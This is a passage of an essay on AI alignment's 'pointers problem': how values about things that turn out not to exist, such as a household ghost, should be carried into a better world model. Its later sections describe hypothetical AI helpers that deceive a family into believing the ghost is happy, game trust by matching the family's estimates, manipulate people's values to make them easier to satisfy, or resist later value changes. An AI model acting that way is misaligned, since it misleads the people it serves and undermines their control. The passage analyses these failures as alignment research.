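Wentworth and Lorell also study a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which can remain partly random even given the observations. They conjectured that wherever one of these exists approximately, a strict one exists with a similar error, and offered a bounty for a proof. They announced a proof of their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but found an invalid step that they could not repair. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples to a step in an attempted proof, though its empirical evidence still favoured the conjecture. A note later added to the original announcement reports a new proof, a year on.

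Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in a related proof in October 2025. Lorell replaced the proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, using a different measure of error. These problems do not affect the translation theorem, which uses the strict definition, but they matter for applying it, since most everyday concepts will meet the conditions only roughly.

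*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual research update, calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that he now focuses mainly on finding the next one. The theory describes which information a good model has to pass around, but explains much less about how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. A reader of the update doubts that the approach will reach human values at all. Concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and an AI system built differently might have no use for them. If so, "happiness" could be harder to translate than "ghost", and the difficulty would remain even if the lodger were alive.

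The published examples do little to settle this. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely considering anything like friendship or goodness. It proposes working carefully through a more varied list: balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness. It gives no results yet. One reader worries that even "chair" might fail, because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them.

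A footnote in the post quotes Wentworth's remark that some of the things he values may not exist, but the list does not test this. Fido is fictitious, but he is listed as an example of an individual dog. Suggestions in the comments include unicorns, magic and divinities, the last because people disagree about whether they exist. The post counts a concept as bound to reality when it gives an agent solid predictive power. The ghost in version A would meet that standard, so it would be useful to add a concept that predicts well even though the thing it was meant to describe does not exist.

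## Deciding what to value when nothing corresponds

A method that always returns its best translation gives the family warm pipes in version A and a utility of 7 every night in version B. Suppose the family rejects both results and accepts that nothing in the house corresponds to the ghost. If they only wanted one ghost to be happy, they can stop buying candles and otherwise live as before. The loss is more serious for someone whose other values all depended on something that turned out not to exist.

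### A morality that rests on ghosts

Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* describes a community that faces a loss of this kind. Its members justify honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives by what pleases their ancestors' ghosts. Suppose one member learns that there are no ghosts and, as Demski imagines, does not trust their own first reaction. They want to know what they would conclude if they were wiser and had thought about it longer.

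A person who stops believing in ancestral ghosts could drop every value that the ghosts used to explain. Demski suggests that this might leave physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing. Truth, family, diligence and life itself would no longer matter much. The person could instead give up only the explanations, so that lying is still bad even though no ancestor objects to it. They could also reinterpret the old aim, so that "making the ancestors happy" means living as the ancestors would have wished. Or they could revise some of their values by asking which ones they would have held anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

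Keeping the values seems to change the least, but it still requires a new decision about how much each one matters. Suppose the person has never told a lie, for fear of upsetting the ghosts, and has never stood to gain more than 20 by lying. Their conduct shows that avoiding a lie matters more to them than gaining 20. If they drop the value, they should now tell a lie that gains them 5. If they keep it, they should still refuse gains of up to 20, but their past choices don't show whether they should refuse a gain of 30, which they would once have decided by asking how angry the ghosts would be.

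This gap is wider if pleasing the ghosts always came first. In an online discussion of such crises, one participant considers people who care more about a god's displeasure than about any amount of anything else. Nearly every act has some tiny chance of pleasing or displeasing the god, so their other preferences would hardly ever have decided anything. Without the god, those preferences have to guide every choice, and these people have no practice in relying on them.

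A reader of Demski's post doubts that real people are like this, and thinks a person has many separate motivations, only a few of which involve ghosts. Someone who learned that there are no ghosts would lose those few and go on protecting their family as before. This is probably right about most people who believe in ghosts, including the household, whose members presumably had reasons to be honest before they heard any knocking. But the reader is describing what moves people to act, while Demski is also asking what they could justify. Someone may go on protecting their family out of affection and still not know what to do when affection conflicts with honesty.

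### Answers from moral error theory

Philosophers have debated a similar question about morality as a whole. Moral error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, hold that when people call an act wrong, they ascribe a property to it that nothing has, so "wrong", like "ghost", applies to nothing. John Burgess asked in 1998 how people who accept this should change their moral practice, if at all. Kalf (2023), in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?*, sorts the replies by whether they would keep, abandon or revise morality.

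An error theorist cannot choose among these responses by asking which is morally right. Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, therefore judges them by how well they serve goals that almost everyone has, such as believing what is true and getting along with friends. Someone who has stopped believing in ghosts similarly cannot choose a response by asking which would please the ancestors.

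Ian Hinckfuss and Richard Garner are abolitionists, who recommend giving up moral thought and talk. Chemists stopped talking about phlogiston once they had good evidence that it did not exist, and abolitionists would treat wrongness the same way. Lutz doubts that people could do this, because moral habits of thought begin in early childhood and may even be innate. He also thinks they would lose friends. If a friend watching a news report about a serial killer says "This is awful, isn't it?", an abolitionist can say nothing, talk about how much he hates serial killers, or explain that the killer has done nothing wrong. Abolitionists would also lose a safeguard, because murder is usually against a person's long-run interests and someone who refuses to consider it is less likely to miscalculate.

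Abolitionists want to give up morality because, as Kalf explains, they think it does more harm than good, as well as because they think moral beliefs are false. Garner complains that morality inflames disputes and makes compromise difficult, and Hinckfuss says that it tends to make societies elitist, authoritarian and dishonest. Anyone who wants the community in the ancestor case to stop valuing diligence should likewise show that people would be better off without it, because a false justification for diligence is not in itself a reason to be lazy.

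Jonas Olson, a conservationist, thinks error theorists should keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and attend to the error theory only in detached settings such as seminars. He thinks people already do something similar when they listen to a brilliant speaker they know is a liar. They believe her during the speech but remain disposed to disbelieve her. Lutz replies that these listeners change their minds during the speech and change them back afterward. Error theorists would be irrational if they held both beliefs at once and fickle if they kept switching between them. The household example suggests a practical problem too. A family that believed in the ghost at home and disbelieved in it elsewhere would still waste money on incense, because home is where they decide to burn it.

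Fictionalists such as Richard Joyce recommend make-believe. In 2001 he proposed that error theorists treat morality as a story and play along with it, like a Sherlock Holmes enthusiast pointing out where in London Holmes saw Moriarty. Lutz objects that this regulates conduct only if people act as though moral claims were true, which is irrational if they are only pretending. The objection seems too strong for small matters. A family can enjoy leaving an empty chair at dinner for a ghost they know doesn't exist. The objection is more convincing when a value has to withstand temptation, since someone who stands to gain a lot from a lie can easily stop pretending.

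The other revisionists would replace moral beliefs with something not systematically false. Expressivists such as Toby Svoboda favour judgements that express emotions or similar attitudes. Lutz favours true beliefs about natural facts. In Kalf's example, "Donating to charity is right" could come to mean that donating maximises utility, or that the speaker approves of it. People could give the moral words these new meanings or stop using the words. Reinterpreting "making the ancestors happy" as doing what they would have approved of is a replacement of this kind. The ancestors really lived, and their letters might help to show what they would have approved of.

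François Jaquet argued in 2020 that most of these replacements are forms of abolition, because the new judgements are not moral ones. Kalf replies that abolitionists could not accept the replacements, because they want to end moralising and other people would still hear the new judgements as moral. This reply works against abolitionists who think morality is harmful, but not against someone who only wants to avoid false beliefs. The dispute matters less in the ancestor case. Two people who refuse to lie because their great-grandparents hated lying will behave alike, even if one says she has kept an old value and the other says he has adopted a new one.

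People who stop believing in ghosts lose only their explanation of why "Lying is wrong" is true, so they can still believe that lying is wrong and look for a better explanation. In this respect, they are better off than error theorists, who deny that "Lying is wrong" is true.

### The argument for rescue

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, argues that discovering what something is made of should not, by default, change how much people value it. In its example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside to be warm, and would not be satisfied with merely feeling warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles.

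The article argues that the heat is still there in the bath water even though it consists of bouncing particles. Someone who pictures the particles may feel no warmth and despair that the universe contains no real heat, because people's feelings attach automatically to the picture of the world they were born with. Physicists have found only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, not that there is no such thing as heat. To conclude that nothing warm has any value, a person must add that only basic ingredients are valuable, which is a value judgement. The article recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should start by feeling about Y as they did about X, though other considerations may change this. For example, if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both.

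Arbital compares three agents. The first loves warmth, does not know what to feel about particles, and wants to resolve its confusion. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and does not want them back. The third cares about the motion of particles exactly as the first cared about warmth. The second and third are both consistent, and neither has an argument that would persuade the other. If the first agent wants only to be consistent, it could become either. The article admits this, and says its case for becoming the third agent has to appeal to the confused person's existing intuitions. That case relies on the thought that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere would not be very sensible.

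The strength of this appeal depends on how much a person would lose. A person's utility can be written as G + V, where G depends only on the ghosts and V covers everything else. Without ghosts, G is the same whatever anyone does, so only V affects the person's choices. The household's V includes sleep, money and one another's company, so the family can drop G and still have much to value. If the people in Demski's community had cared only about the ghosts, they would have no reason to prefer one act to another. Wanting to avoid this outcome is a good reason for them to keep valuing honesty and family, but not to find a substitute for the ghosts.

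### From things made of parts to things that do not exist

Heat is an easy case because something in the world does what people thought heat did. Particle motion explains how heat melts ice and why it flows from hotter things to colder ones. By contrast, a reader of the article asks whether you should bring someone lemonade if they ask for orange juice and there is none in the refrigerator. Lemonade would help if they were thirsty, but not if they were baking an orange cake. The warm pipes are likewise at best a substitute for what the family wants, and someone should tell the family this before they accept them.

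Arbital uses the example of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, to discuss valuing things that do not exist. Suppose people had come to believe that caloric was what made warmth good. When scientists rejected caloric, these people could go back to liking warmth, without having to find the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that instead. The article calls this "rewind and rescue", because people first undo the reasoning that followed from the factual mistake and then rescue the feelings they began with. It treats loss of faith in the same way. Someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants, and who now thinks there is no God, can despair, look for the closest thing to a God, or return to their original feelings and apply them to the world as it is. According to the article, all three are consistent, but a confused person would probably find the last most appealing.

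If the family identified the ghost with the pipes, it would be like valuing electricity for the sake of caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat. Rewinding would take them back to what they felt before anyone mentioned a ghost. If talk of the ghost began after a death, they may have felt grief and affection, which they can still express by looking after the grave. If the grandmother made up the ghost to keep children out of the cellar, the only value left to keep is her concern for the children, and a lock on the cellar door would protect them better than the story.

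Some people have no earlier feelings to go back to. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who are born with an urge to obey a Hive Queen and a sense that she knows everything. If they come to doubt this, they have to adapt the urge, perhaps by obeying a queen who knows a great deal. Demski's community may be in a similar position if its children learn about the ghosts while learning what honesty is.

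Rewinding could also discard good values that people reached through mistakes. Arbital points out that nobody is born believing that all sapient beings should have rights, and that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. An atheist who went back to the feelings of infancy might lose that opposition along with the belief in God. This counts against Demski's suggested test for partly revising values, which is to ask what the person would have come to value anyway. Someone who learned honesty only because of the ghosts might still be right to keep it.

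Preserving people's moral theories is also dangerous, because people are bad at constructing them and many are incoherent or cruel. The article leaves open which theories to preserve. One suggestion is to have someone look at each policy's results and reject the policy if they are horrified. But the ancient Greeks might have been horrified to learn how little people in the future would value a glorious death in battle.

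### How people manage such changes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI, doubts that people have any general method for carrying their values into a new ontology. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, with goals defined in terms of coins and other everyday objects. A prankster replaces the robot's model of the world with one from particle physics. Its utility function cannot process the new inputs, so the robot crashes.

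People can still act on their values after learning physics, but Dai thinks this is because they never adopt physics as their basic view of the world. They still think of the world as made up of themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and they use physics as a set of extra formulas for particular occasions. This has worked well so far, but he expects it to fail in a future where one person may have a huge number of copies, or where many minds may merge into one. If Dai is right, the heat example makes rescue look more familiar than it is, because people who value warmth have never had to decide which particle motions to value.

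Dai thinks people would want a principled translation of their values, because moral arbitrariness bothers them. But evolution put their models of the world together piecemeal, so there may be no principled translation. He therefore takes seriously the possibility that the problem has no solution and that nihilism is justified. This is a useful check on the argument for rescue, which assumes there is something sensible for a confused person to become. But as one of his readers points out, a piecemeal origin also makes it likely that many translations are acceptable. A person can choose among them without proving that one is best.

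Dai regards losing faith in God as a mild change at most, because the new model is just the old one with the number of gods set to zero. The household's discovery would be mild by the same standard. Another reader disagrees and thinks learning that something is unreal is much harder than learning that it is made of parts. If pain is real, it can be described in terms of physics and logic, so a value about pain, unlike one about ghosts, has something to apply to. Each seems right about a different part of the task. Removing ghosts from a model is easier than describing pain in terms of particles, but it is harder to say what should happen to the value afterwards.

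Losing a central belief has affected people very differently. The Week's *Is devout faith a blessing — or curse?* describes George Scialabba, who lost the faith he had found in Opus Dei, a Catholic organisation. A doctor reported that "the pieces of his life never came back together". One of Dai's readers recalls being depressed for about two weeks after ceasing to believe that the universe had a meaning. The reader then decided that caring about things did not require the universe to have one, and says that life has been better since. Two anecdotes are too few to establish which outcome is more common, but Scialabba's case is a reason not to treat losing a belief as just updating a model.

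### A helper who does not share the belief

A helper may know that there is no ghost before the family does. Wentworth's original essay on *The Pointers Problem* describes the dilemma this creates for an AI system. The believer's model is wrong, so an AI that uses it will predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variable on which the believer's utility depends. In version A, a helper with the family's model would put candles in the window to cheer up a ghost, while a helper with the plumber's model would know what makes the knocks but have no variable for the ghost's mood.

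The helper could avoid the dilemma by persuading the family that the ghost is happy. It might muffle the knocks at night and report in the morning that all was well. The family's estimate would rise to 10, but they wanted the ghost to be happy, not just to believe that it was. They would also keep paying for candles they might have given up if they had known the truth. It is different if the helper tells them what is in the walls and lets them decide what follows.

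Demski makes the same point about a real illness. He imagines people who want to eliminate depression but cannot understand it as a network of symptoms. An AI system understands the network in detail but has no single variable for depression in its model. The system should not try to convince people that depression has been cured. It also should not adopt their cruder model, because its detailed knowledge could make it a better doctor.

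Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible and having the helper pursue the translated values. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that the helper should then fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. He would like this behavior to follow from the definition of the helper's goal rather than from an extra rule. The formal methods that gave every night in version B a utility of 7 show why this matters.

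In a discussion of the essay, Wentworth agreed that translation fails outright for ghosts. He expected a good method to return an error in such cases, as a computer program does, instead of a wrong answer. This would be a clear improvement, but the helper would still have to decide whether to buy the incense, and Wentworth accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle such errors.

Demski proposes that the helper may use any model, provided the believer expects a robust correlation between the helper's estimates and the true value of what the believer cares about. Demski warns against asking for a correlation with the believer's estimate instead, since a helper could achieve that by fooling the believer.

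The difference is easy to calculate in the family's original model, where the ghost is equally likely to be happy or unhappy. If the family guesses "happy" after a quiet night and "unhappy" after a noisy one, the model implies that the guesses are right 80% of the time. With happy scored as +1 and unhappy as −1, the guesses have a correlation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with the mood. Suppose the family believes that one helper identifies the mood correctly 95% of the time, and that this helper's mistakes have nothing to do with the noise. A second helper repeats the family's guesses.

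| | Correlation with the mood | Correlation with the family's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent helper | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Helper that repeats the family's guesses | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A family that wanted a helper to track the mood would choose the first one, even though it would contradict them on 23% of nights, but if they rewarded a helper for agreeing with them, they would choose the second.

People can trust someone else's judgement about a variable in their own models. Demski gives the example of an imaginary psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed someone is. They can have a concept of depression without believing that they understand it best.

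If the house has no ghost, there is no ghost's mood to track, and the correlations in the table describe only what the family believes. Demski accepts this. He thinks that because hidden variables may not objectively exist, people have to say for themselves what would count as a more accurate model of them. But people can have bad judgement. A family that trusts a medium more than a plumber would get a helper that listens to the medium. Demski therefore proposes using the standards people would endorse on reflection, rather than those they happen to apply. This is more sensible but harder, since somebody first has to work out what the family would endorse.

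The proposal does allow a helper to change the family's mind about whether there is a ghost. Suppose the family gives the ghost a probability of 0.9 and trusts a plumber to say correctly whether there is one 95% of the time. If the plumber says there is no ghost, the probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

By the earlier formula, 5p − 1, a stick of incense still has an expected gain of 0.6. If a second plumber independently agrees with the first, the probability falls to about 0.02, and a stick has an expected loss of about 0.9. A helper that was already certain would have refused to buy any after the first inspection, when the family still had good reason to want it.

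Demski thinks the helper should use the believer's beliefs as well as their values. If an AI system thought the moon was made of blue cheese and its user did not, the user could not trust its plans, however well it understood what the user wanted. He argues that starting from the user's beliefs loses nothing, because a user with good reason to trust the system's model will come to accept its conclusions. This holds if the user updates sensibly, but the approach would not help a family so certain the ghost exists that they would not change their minds whatever plumbers told them.

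One reader of Wentworth's essay thinks this effort is unnecessary. If people have values about things that do not exist, an AI system with the same values will waste some time and energy on them, but no more harmfully than people do. The reader is right about a family that buys a cheap stick of incense. But people waste little on ghosts partly because they have few resources, and a powerful system could devote far more to the same aim. The reader also assumes that the system will treat ghosts as the believer does, which a helper with a better model of the world cannot straightforwardly do.

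A reader of Demski's post notes that people might burn incense to please the ghosts, to fit in with their neighbours or because they like the smell. The reader argues that since there are no ghosts, the custom must have other explanations, some of which may be values worth serving. The argument goes too far, because a false belief in ghosts is enough to explain why someone burns incense for them. It is still worth checking for other motives. A helper could offer the family unscented incense, or see whether they burn any when the neighbours are away.

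If the family asks the helper what to value now, the helper may have a stake in the answer. Demski warns that a system that is told to satisfy people's values, but is still uncertain what they are, has an incentive to make those values easier to satisfy. It could persuade the family to drop honesty and diligence along with the ghost. One safeguard is for the helper to serve only the values the family has at that moment, so it gains nothing by changing them. Its goals would then shift whenever the family's did. Another is to fix its goals when the family first switches it on. That would make the helper more consistent, but it might try to stop the family from abandoning its old values later.
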